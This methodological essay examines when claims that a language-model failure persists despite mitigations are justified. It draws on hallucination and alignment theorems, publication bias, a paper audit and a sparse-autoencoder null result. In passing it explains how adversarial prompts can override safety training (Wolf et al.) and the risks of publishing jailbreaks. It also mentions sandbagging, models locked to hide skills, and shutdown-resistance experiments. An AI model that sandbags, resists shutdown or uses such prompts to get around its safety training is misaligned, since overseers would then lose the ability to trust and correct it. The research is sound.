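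Running ten tasks 30 times each gives a good estimate for those ten tasks but reveals little about others. Reports need to state what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts are risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

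Even when test prompts are independent, they can bound the failure rate in deployment only if they resemble what users will send. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of ordinary user requests. The benchmark prompts might be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

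If the model were sandbagging, the independence assumption would fail because all its failures would come from one decision to underperform. Ten thousand failures could then provide little more evidence than a handful.

An adaptive search counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred attacks, each based on the response to the last. A second independent trial has to start from the beginning, without using anything learned from the first. The same is true of a prompt optimiser. If it fails in 20 independent runs, the chance that another run would succeed is below about 14% with 95% confidence, whether each run tried ten prompts or a thousand.

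## Can a theorem show that no mitigation will work?

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of interventions at once, including those nobody has thought of. Testing prompts provides evidence only about the source they were drawn from, however many a team tries. But a proof holds only for systems that meet its assumptions, so anyone who wants to fix the failure can look for an assumption to break. Researchers have proved such results about false answers, bad behaviour that training suppresses, and what a model can compute before it writes anything down.

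### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no architecture, training method or prompt can stop language models from hallucinating, or producing plausible falsehoods. They treat a model as a program that gives an output for every input string s, and assume that each input has exactly one correct output, f(s). By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

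The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the input strings as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define the truth so that it disagrees with each model on the input of the same number:

f(sᵢ) = any string other than hᵢ(sᵢ)

Every model on the list is now wrong on at least one input. If f(sᵢ) differs from the outputs of all the models up to hᵢ, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof works for any list that a program can generate, and one such list contains every existing language model.

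However, the proof starts with the models and then builds a truth to contradict them, whereas real facts do not depend on which models exist. For any computable truth, the program that computes it gets every answer right and counts as a model under the paper's definition. The theorem therefore shows that no single model would be right whatever the truth was, but it does not identify a question that every model gets wrong.

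Xu and colleagues list some concrete tasks that current models must fail, but most of those limits come from running time. For example, a model can't write out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet when n is large, because there are 2ⁿ of them.

Xu and colleagues identify two ways around their own theorem. The first is to let the model consult a database or another outside source. The theorem does not apply then, because the model learns about the truth from more than its training examples. The second is to let the model decline to answer.

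Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, in which every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs under the same fixed ground truth. But they deny that it explains any practical problem, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users enter input 1 half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, input 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every input after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but users enter one of them only about once in a million questions.

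Suzuki and colleagues then prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. The method in the proof memorises the answers in its training data and returns a blank for everything else. It needs an impractical amount of data, since an alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 4 × 10²⁸ possible inputs of twenty characters. They offer the method only as a tool for the proof.

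Their result refutes the claim that computability forces a noticeable error rate, but it doesn't show whether any practical mitigation would bring the rate close to zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless asserts that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. The diagonal argument can't support a claim about rates because it doesn't show how often users enter the inputs on which a model fails.

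### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive a hallucination rate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their theorem applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies, just as it rains on 30% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. It covers arbitrary facts that a model can't infer from any rule, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

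The proof begins with an old statistical estimate. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is close to the probability that the next fact will be one the sample did not contain. A calibrated model must therefore reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability, and if unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true,

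hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Suppose 20% of the facts appear once, there are a million documents, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms come to about 0.7 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time. If its miscalibration is 20 points, the theorem doesn't guarantee any hallucination.

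Training on next-word prediction pushes a model towards calibration, but developers can reduce hallucination with later training that makes the model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from their result that hallucination is inevitable.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theorem to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a system that uses a calculator and a database of answers to respond to a fixed set of questions, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because it would be useless at predicting ordinary text.

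### What abstaining costs

A system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. In a formal theory of arithmetic, some sentences have proofs, others have refutations, and the rest have neither. Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest.

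If such a program existed, the sentences for which it outputs "yes" would form a computable set that contains everything provable and nothing refutable. Logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists. The theorem does not apply to a program that may run forever. That program can search through all possible proofs and stop when it finds a proof or a refutation, but it will never stop on a sentence that has neither.

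The obstacle is also absent from simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle answer every question. Xu and colleagues still list that subject among the tasks that current models fail at, because any general method for it takes an enormous amount of time. Imamura stresses that the theorem gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

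In practice, abstaining also costs points on tests. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing always has at least as high an expected score as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks score answers as simply right or wrong. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess that has probability p of being right is then

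p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and the model should guess only if it is more than 75% sure.

The same team's follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple way of making models abstain. Four models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The rate of wrong answers in the table is calculated from two published scores, so it may be off by a point because of rounding.

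| Model | Correct without → with the check | Wrong without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

A crude check cut wrong answers by about two thirds in three of the four models, but it also removed 3 to 13 points' worth of correct answers. Whether it counts as a mitigation depends on how many correct answers the user is willing to lose.

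Telling the models about the penalty worked less well. When the question stated a reward for abstaining equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Models also rarely express doubt unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. Models can abstain, so the claim that no mitigation could work is false, but getting them to abstain at the right times is a separate problem.

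### Behaviour that training leaves behind

The most cited theorem about harmful behaviour is by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. A model learns from many kinds of text, so they describe its output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training can make α, the weight of the bad component, very small. But if α is above zero and the two components are sufficiently distinct, there is provably some prompt after which the model behaves almost as badly as P₋ alone.

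The idea behind the proof is Bayes' rule. The text of a prompt is evidence about which component is at work, so text that is more typical of the bad component increases that component's weight. Suppose each such sentence adds β to the logarithm of the odds on average. After n sentences the log-odds are about

ln[α/(1 − α)] + nβ

which eventually becomes positive, however small α was. If α is one in a million and β is 1, the odds are even after about 14 sentences. Training that makes α a thousand times smaller adds only about seven more. They also prove, under similar assumptions, that neither a protective instruction at the start of the prompt nor choosing the best of several answers guarantees good behaviour.

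The theorem concerns how a model behaves under the worst possible prompt. A model could behave well on practically every request it receives and still meet the theorem's conditions, so the result does not show that safety training fails in ordinary use. It also doesn't establish how much effort an attacker would need, although Wolf and colleagues did demonstrate the effect on LLaMA-family models.

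The theorem does not rule out every mitigation. Its first condition fails if training removes the behaviour completely, though no practical test could confirm that it had. That condition requires a whole component that stays distinct as the text gets longer, so the tiny probability that a model gives to almost any string does not meet it. The theorem also does not apply if the prompt it requires is longer than the model accepts. It assumes that nothing alters the model while it runs, so it does not cover edits to internal activations. Nor does it cover a separate program that blocks suspicious prompts or harmful answers, though such a program may have failures of its own.

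A newer theorem could more directly support a claim that a failure will persist. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that any training method can achieve for a given amount of change to the original model's output distribution. In tests on safety and summarisation, choosing the best of N answers came close to this limit. If the failure rate at the limit were still unacceptable, no training method could fix the failure with the same amount of change. A developer could still allow a larger change or start from a different model. The limit also assumes a perfect measure of reward, which real training lacks.

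### Work that does not fit into one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all parts of the input in parallel, so a transformer that must answer immediately can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is.

This is a problem for tasks in which each step needs the result of the last, such as tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long series of shuffles. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for series of every length. Proofs of such limits translate the network into a restricted formal language and show that the language can't express the task. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal found such a language for transformers whose numerical precision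 grows slowly with the input, and it can express statements about all, some or most positions in a text.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by the same two researchers, shows that a model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps before it answers. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so writing a thousand words gives it a thousand passes in sequence. In the cup task, it can write down the ball's position after every shuffle, so it only needs to work out one shuffle at a time.

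If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input's length (as a fixed power of it), these models can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They can solve all of these because the written text can record the state of a simple computer after each step. An ordinary computer could also simulate all the passes in polynomial time, so the models can't solve any problem outside P.

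"Transformers cannot track a changing state" is therefore a fair summary of the limit for models that must answer immediately, but it is false for models that can write out their steps. Even the limit on immediate answers concerns inputs of unbounded length, so a model with enough layers might handle twenty shuffles. The positive result proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Neither theorem explains why reasoning models failed on moderately long puzzles in Apple's study, where they were free to write out their steps.

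### Explanations that predict what will work

Few model failures have a theorem proving that no mitigation will work. A causal explanation can partly substitute for one, because it implies that interventions should fail if they leave the cause in place and work if they remove it.

For example, the model DeepSeek-V3, in ten trials, answered that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to models receiving text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of single letters. If so, searching the web should not help, but spelling the word out should. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells it out and reliably gets the right answer.

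R1 also had different training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. A better test would put spaces between the letters for V3 and, as a control, let it write the same amount of unrelated text before answering. If the explanation is right, the spaces will help and the unrelated text will not.

A confirmed prediction of this sort can be stronger evidence than a long list of failures. Suppose a team considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the failure has a cause that no prompt of a certain kind can affect. Under the second, one such prompt in a hundred works, but the team has not yet found one. A hundred failed prompts raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 73%. Now suppose the first hypothesis also predicts that some unusual change to the input will fix the failure. The change has a 90% chance of working if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance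 if it is false. If it works, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%. The team would need 219 failed prompts to reach the same probability, or about 2,200 if only one prompt in a thousand works under the second hypothesis.

The successful change also shows that the test can detect a fix, which a list of failures can't show. But the prediction supports an explanation only if it doesn't also follow from rival explanations. In the car-wash study, stating the hidden condition improved the models' accuracy, as it would have under almost any explanation. The prediction that extended reasoning would not help was riskier, because extended reasoning helps on many other tasks.

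Failed predictions are useful too. The theory about facts that appear once implies that models should invent birthdays but seldom invent references to books and articles, which training data usually mention many times. Yet invented references have been a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues (2026) suggest a different cause for these, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, letting the model look titles up should help even when the database contains nothing beyond the training data. Until someone tests that, this explanation has less support than the theory about facts that appear once, because the researchers proposed it to account for a result they already knew.

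An explanation of a failure is evidence that the failure will survive an intervention only if the intervention leaves the cause in place. The interventions that do so may not match a familiar category, such as prompting. For example, even if models miscounted letters entirely because they read text in chunks, it would be false to say "no prompt can fix this", because a prompt can ask the model to spell the word first.

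How easily the explanation could fail its test also matters. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) traces three failures of reasoning models to training that never rewards abstaining. It specifies in advance that a single intervention would refute this explanation if it fixed all three failures at once without involving abstention. This test is weak because three separate fixes, none involving abstention, would not count as a refutation, even though they would show that none of the failures needed abstention as a remedy.

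The 2026 experiment showed that the consistency check raises a model's score when the question states how abstaining is rewarded. The theory that scoring rules cause models to guess also predicts that models developed under such scoring will hallucinate less. Checking that prediction would be a clearer test of the theory, but it would require training or selecting models on those scores, which the experiment did not do.

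## Are negative results published, and at their true scope?

Controls, trial counts and proofs help readers only if researchers publish them and state what they cover. A team whose mitigation had no effect has little to show for its work and may never write it up, so other teams repeat the attempt. If a team has found a striking failure, it already has a paper, and searching hard for a fix might only weaken that paper.

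If failed mitigations go unpublished, readers see mostly the ones that worked, and model failures look easier to fix than they are. Papers whose authors barely searched for a fix have the opposite effect, making failures look harder to fix. The two errors need not cancel out, because they affect different papers.

### Failed attempts that nobody reports

The clearest measurements come from other fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a study by Fanelli of over 4,600 papers from several disciplines, in which the share with positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which a journal commits to publishing whatever the outcome. The share of positive results was 96% in 152 ordinary papers and 44% in 71 registered reports. This gap suggests that the high share in ordinary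 papers isn't only due to researchers choosing their hypotheses well. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap either, because authors choose the format themselves and may use registered reports for their riskier ideas.

In a study closer to AI, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak version of the traditional method. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning performs worse. The weak comparisons are also indirect evidence about reports of striking failures. An author who wants a new method to win gains nothing by improving the method it is compared with, and an author reporting a persistent failure likewise gains nothing by improving the mitigations.

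None of these figures measures how many failed safety mitigations go unpublished. Medical researchers can estimate such a number by comparing registered trials with published ones, but most AI experiments are never registered. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers rarely publish negative results, and attributes this to journal rejections, the time it takes to write up the results, and the few citations they receive.

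*Dead Science Walking* (2026) gives the distortion a formula, the null result gap:

Δ = P(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − P(the hypothesis is true)

Both probabilities are for hypotheses that appear in the literature. If papers present 92% of them as successful and 36% are true, the gap is 0.56. For mitigations, suppose 40 teams each test an instruction that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed by luck. If only the teams that see a success publish, about two papers will appear, about 38 failures will go unpublished, and the instruction will appear to work in every published test.

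The paper's main concern is that AI systems that do research will learn from this record how often ideas work. Chen and colleagues' agents began by surveying published work, so they could not have avoided a dead end that nobody had reported. But the agents also recorded their own failures as they ran, and publishing such records would take little extra work.

### An audit of 18,574 papers

The suspicion about striking failures could be tested directly by comparing how hard authors looked for a fix with how much work outsiders later needed to find one. The shutdown experiments fit the suspicion, though they are only one case, and a famous one. Palisade described only a handful of wordings as attempted fixes, and a commenter found a wording that nearly eliminated the behaviour.

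In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied a related problem on a much larger scale by measuring how far the models tested in published evaluations trail the best one available at the time. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". Removing duplicates, non-English papers and most informal publications left 112,303 papers.

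DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, then screened each title and abstract, keeping papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers. Many are about medicine, and the rest cover law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other subjects. Using a separate sample, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that they found about 60% of the eligible papers on two of the catalogue's main AI topics.

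They measured distance on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5 a score of 150:

gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model the paper tested

Most papers do not say when the tests took place, so the audit assumes a date 180 days before publication.

| What the audit measured | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
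| Median gap, with test dates mostly assumed | 12,668 | 10.45 points |
| Median gap, where the paper gives its test date | 746 | 3.52 points |
| Growth of the gap | 12,242 | 4.07 points a year |
| Abstracts that draw a conclusion about "AI" in general | 18,565 | 52.5% |
| Abstracts that say whether reasoning was on, for models that offer it | 1,044 | 2.2% |
| Full texts that say whether reasoning was on | 524 | 21.2% |

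A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Its size depends heavily on the assumed test date. The median would be 14.84 points if the tests in every paper without a stated date were run on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they were run a year earlier. The median and the growth were both above zero under every assumption. Authors who state their test dates may be more careful in choosing models, so the figure of 3.52 for their papers may not hold for the rest.

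Slow publishing does not account for the whole gap. In 4,014 papers, the developer had already released a stronger model from the same family within 90 days of the tested one. In 2,588 of these, the audit recorded GPT-3.5 Turbo as the tested model when GPT-4 was available. The tested model may have been better than that in some cases, because the audit counts an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

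The figure of 52.5% is corrected for the reading model's mistakes, using 231 papers that two people had also labelled. The odds that an abstract generalises to "AI" rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical but typical case in which researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, then report in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. The study may be sound, but a result for one model in one configuration doesn't support the abstract's claim about all language models.

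The audit also tested whether papers with negative conclusions lag further behind the best model than papers with positive ones, as they would if researchers often found failures by testing weak models. After adjusting for subject, year and journal, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best model, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. They therefore could not confirm that negative papers lag further behind.

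This null result is more informative than most because the interval includes extra lags of only up to about a fiftieth of the median gap. Its weakness is that the reading model's labels of conclusions as positive or negative agreed with the human labels slightly less often than the audit's own standard required, and labelling errors could bias the estimate in either direction.

The test also measures the choice of model, not the effort put into fixing a failure. A team that tried only one prompt on the best model on the market and reported that the failure persists would have a gap of zero. The test therefore leaves open whether researchers who report striking failures search too little for a fix.

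Gringras and Salahshoor, who also propose a reporting checklist, warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say which conclusions a newer model would overturn. Some would survive; for example, Utsho and colleagues saw accuracy on long puzzles collapse in models much newer than those in Apple's study.

### A null result at its proper size

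In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a null result on sparse autoencoders, a method it favoured. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a few active features, drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people can recognise, such as a language or a bridge.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the raw activations. They trained both methods on 4,046 prompts to the model Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

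On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe would rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The team had expected the features to do better, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should pick up fewer accidental patterns. But classifiers that used a single feature could not even fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

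Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, so they then trained new ones on conversations and fine-tuned the old ones in several ways. This closed about half the gap. They also reported that the comparison was unfair to the autoencoders in one way. They had noticed from one feature that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they corrected this before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false clue.

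The team said it would give this research lower priority, but that autoencoders were not useless and that it could not confidently extrapolate to every test on unfamiliar data. The result alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups using autoencoders had also failed to beat simple methods at steering models and at removing knowledge from them. The team left the cause open. The autoencoders might have learned the model's concepts badly, or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts.

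The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe on this task. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right ones. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that if people justify a tool by its usefulness, failure at a useful task counts against it. Marks's objection limits what we can conclude from the result about the model's concepts, but it does not affect the practical finding.

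Other groups have since tested the finding and its possible causes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which covers 113 classification tasks, reports a similar null result and likewise does not rule out benefits elsewhere. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the failed tests all started from a concept the researchers already had in mind. The successes mostly came from using autoencoders to discover concepts nobody had specified, such as what makes people click on a headline.

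Work on the causes suggests that autoencoders do learn badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) traced failures on new combinations of concepts to poorly learned dictionaries. It also tested an older technique, which learns a dictionary and then works out the active features separately for each input. This technique beat standard autoencoders on all eight datasets tested with Gemma 2 2B, but in artificial tests it also learned poor dictionaries when there were many concepts.

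In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found and repaired another fault. A few enormous activations made the most important features differ between training runs. In the affected models, the repair raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But average accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than one point in every model. The fault was also nearly absent from Gemma 2 9B, so it probably does not explain the 2025 result.

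Later in 2025, several of the same Google DeepMind researchers released a new set of autoencoders. Their paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), cites a surge of work that uses autoencoders to study how models carry out complex behaviour. That is consistent with the team's earlier report, but it would have been embarrassing if the team had declared the whole method a failure.

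### Where a null result can go

Smith and colleagues did not think their findings suited a paper, so they posted them online as a collection of "snippets". The Google DeepMind team had previously published a similar collection of small studies, replications and negative results that did not meet its bar for a paper. Posting this way is fast, and critics such as Marks can respond publicly within days. The site's editors promoted the 2025 post partly because it reported negative results.

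Ordinary conferences sometimes accept null results too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. But a null result about a fashionable method attracts more interest than a report that an obscure prompt did not work. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post recalled finding in 2023 that simple methods did well at classifying and steering. Those results appeared only as a single figure in a longer paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that a separate paper might have helped.

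Researchers can publish less newsworthy failures at workshops. Two series that began in 2020, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, invite papers about ideas that did not work. *Reproducibility* calls for more funding for such workshops. But researchers usually get less credit for a workshop paper than for a conference paper, so a busy team may still not write up a failed mitigation.

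Preregistration tackles the problem before a study starts, by having researchers post their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a public site that records the date. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for registered reports and says that researchers in natural language processing rarely discussed preregistration. The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021.

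*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people use "preregistration" for both reviewer-approved and unreviewed plans. The difference matters for null results because an unreviewed plan does not oblige anyone to publish the outcome, though outsiders can at least see that a study began and ask what happened to it.

The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor shows that announcing a plan in advance can help even when nobody has reviewed it. The plan included their test of positive and negative conclusions, so readers would have noticed if they had dropped the test when it failed. They also list their departures from the plan, such as replacing the model that was meant to read the papers with a cheaper one and never running a planned check that used only affordable models.

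Preregistration fits a search for mitigations less well. Researchers can try a few prompts on a public model before registering, and if they base new prompts on earlier failures, they can't list them all in advance. But they can register the budget, the threshold for success, the acceptable side effects and the held-out tasks. The developer may also replace the model while the plan is under review, so the plan could commit the team to testing the strongest model available on the day the search begins.

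### When the counterexample is dangerous

A fix for an unwanted behaviour is usually safe to publish, but a successful elicitation may not be. Suppose a developer says that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, and a tester finds a prompt that gets useful instructions out of it. The prompt refutes the developer's claim, but publishing it would also give the instructions to anyone who wants them. Some persistence claims carry a similar risk, because a paper showing that no known defence stops a particular attack also helps attackers choose which attack to use.

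The danger of publishing depends on how much harm the skill could do, how easily readers could repeat the method, and whether anyone can still respond. A one-line prompt is riskier to publish than a description of an expensive training run. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the tester can wait to publish until the developer has blocked the prompt. Waiting does not help if people have already downloaded the weights, because the developer cannot block the prompt on their copies.

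Keeping methods secret also has drawbacks. Four of the six jailbreaks in Smith and colleagues' experiment came from public sources, so defenders benefit from public attacks too. Secrecy can leave a false claim of inability uncorrected in the literature, where readers will keep citing it. This makes models look less capable than they are, probably most of all for the most dangerous skills, which testers have the most reason to keep quiet about.

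A tester can publish the model version, the score, the type of intervention and the budget without revealing the prompt or the training data. That is enough to contradict a claim such as "no prompt reveals this skill", if readers believe the report. To give readers a reason to believe it, the tester can share the full method with the developer and a government institute, and ask the institute to repeat the test and announce whether it worked.

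The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the method, a short code computed from the text that is practically impossible to reverse. If the method later becomes safe to release, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. A short prompt needs random characters added before hashing, or people could find it by guessing. The hash proves that the text existed when the hash was published, but not that the method worked.

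Another option is to demonstrate the method on a harmless skill. The password-locked models hid only skills such as mathematics and coding, so researchers could safely publish how to recover those skills. The demonstration is less reassuring if the same method would also recover dangerous skills. For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead published an outline of its attempt to make the model dangerous and the results, but did not release the models it trained in that attempt.

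Even the results of a search that finds nothing can help attackers. A detailed list of failed attempts saves them the trouble of repeating those attempts and shows them which approaches the testers never tried. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing a summary and giving the full list to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

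## What should a reviewer demand before accepting the claim?

The authors have usually finished their experiments by the time a reviewer reads the claim that a failure survives every mitigation. The reviewer can ask for more evidence or for a weaker claim. Weakening the claim takes less work and often needs only a sentence that names the model, the mitigations and the effort spent.

### Four strengths of claim

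The scale below is a new proposal, not part of any published standard. Steps 2 and 3 each add to the requirements above them, while step 4 needs a different kind of evidence.

| Step | What the paper must contain | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The failure occurs in the tested set-up | Exact model version, test date and settings; the tasks and scoring method; the number of trials, with an interval | "In June 2026, model X invented a reference in 60 of 200 answers." |
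| 2. It survives the listed mitigations | The full text or recipe of each mitigation; its result and side effects; the failure rate that would count as a fix | "None of these five instructions brought the rate below 20%." |
| 3. It survives a described search | The class searched; the budget; a log of every attempt; the search's hit rate on positive controls; held-out tasks | "A 40-hour search over prompts, which had found 8 of 10 planted fixes, found none that brought the rate below 5%." |
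| 4. No mitigation in a defined class removes it | A proof whose assumptions hold for this model, or a test of every member of the class | "None of the API's five reasoning settings brings the rate below 5%." |

Most papers that try a few hand-written prompts can reach step 2 without further experiments. Step 3 is much harder because of the hit rate, the share of planted fixes that are found, and even a high measured rate is uncertain. Finding 8 of 10 planted fixes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hit rate as low as about 50%.

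Step 4 is easy for a small class. If an API offers five levels of reasoning effort, a team can test all five. A claim about every prompt of under a hundred words needs a proof, because nobody can test them all. A causal explanation that has passed a risky test isn't enough for step 4, but it does justify adding a prediction, labelled as one, that similar mitigations will fail.

When the claim is that a model cannot do something, elicitation takes the place of mitigation, and the difficulty of the test also matters. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a poor score on an easy test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a skill. Their made-up example is a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, which is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score below the 60% that human novices reach would be strong evidence against the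 dangerous skill, while a higher score would be only minor evidence for it. A poor score on a test harder than the real task would not give the inability claim the same support.

### What existing checklists ask for

Nobody has written a checklist specifically for negative claims about language models, but three lists cover parts of the problem. STREAM has 28 criteria for how AI developers report tests of their models' chemical and biological skills. VERSIO-AI, which Gringras and Salahshoor proposed alongside their audit, has 13 items for papers that test a named model on an applied task. The oldest list, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), covers defences of image classifiers.

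| What a negative claim needs | VERSIO-AI | STREAM | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Provider's identifier | Version, and whether it matches the released one | Release of the tested model and code |
| Test date | Yes | No separate item | No |
| Terms of the claim | Whether it concerns the best models or a lower tier | Scores that would rule the skill in or out, and whether the testers set them beforehand | The attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities |
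| What the team tried | Prompting, tools, scaffold, reasoning mode | Elicitation methods, prompts, limits on time and tokens | Every attack, with its settings |
| A search adapted to the target | No | How the testers designed their prompts | Yes, as the most important part |
| Enough searching | No | How hard the testers tried to get past safeguards, for example in hours | Doubling an attack's steps should not help |
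| A search that works on known cases | No | No | New attacks should succeed on models known to be weak |
| Statistical uncertainty | Number of runs per question | Intervals and number of runs | No |
| Side effects | No | No | Accuracy when nobody is attacking |
| What would overturn the claim | No separate item | Yes, and whether the testers registered it | A precise threat model, so that the claim is falsifiable |
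| How long the claim lasts | Only through the test date | A forecast for the next 3 to 6 months, longer for open weights | No |

The 2019 list is the most useful for judging a search. Its doubling test applies to prompts almost unchanged. If going from 100 prompts to 200 still lowers the best failure rate, the search has not finished. The comparison needs fresh tasks, because the best of 200 prompts can score better than the best of 100 by luck.

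Another of its recommendations has to be turned around. Carlini and colleagues advise counting a defence as broken on an image if any of the attacks succeeds on it, since an attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Someone deploying a language model normally needs one prompt that works across all questions. The relevant figure is therefore the failure rate of the best single prompt:

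min over prompts m of [ average over questions x of F(m, x) ]

Choosing the best prompt separately for each question makes the failure rate look much lower than it is under any single prompt. If four prompts each fail on a random half of the questions, only about 6% of questions fail under all four.

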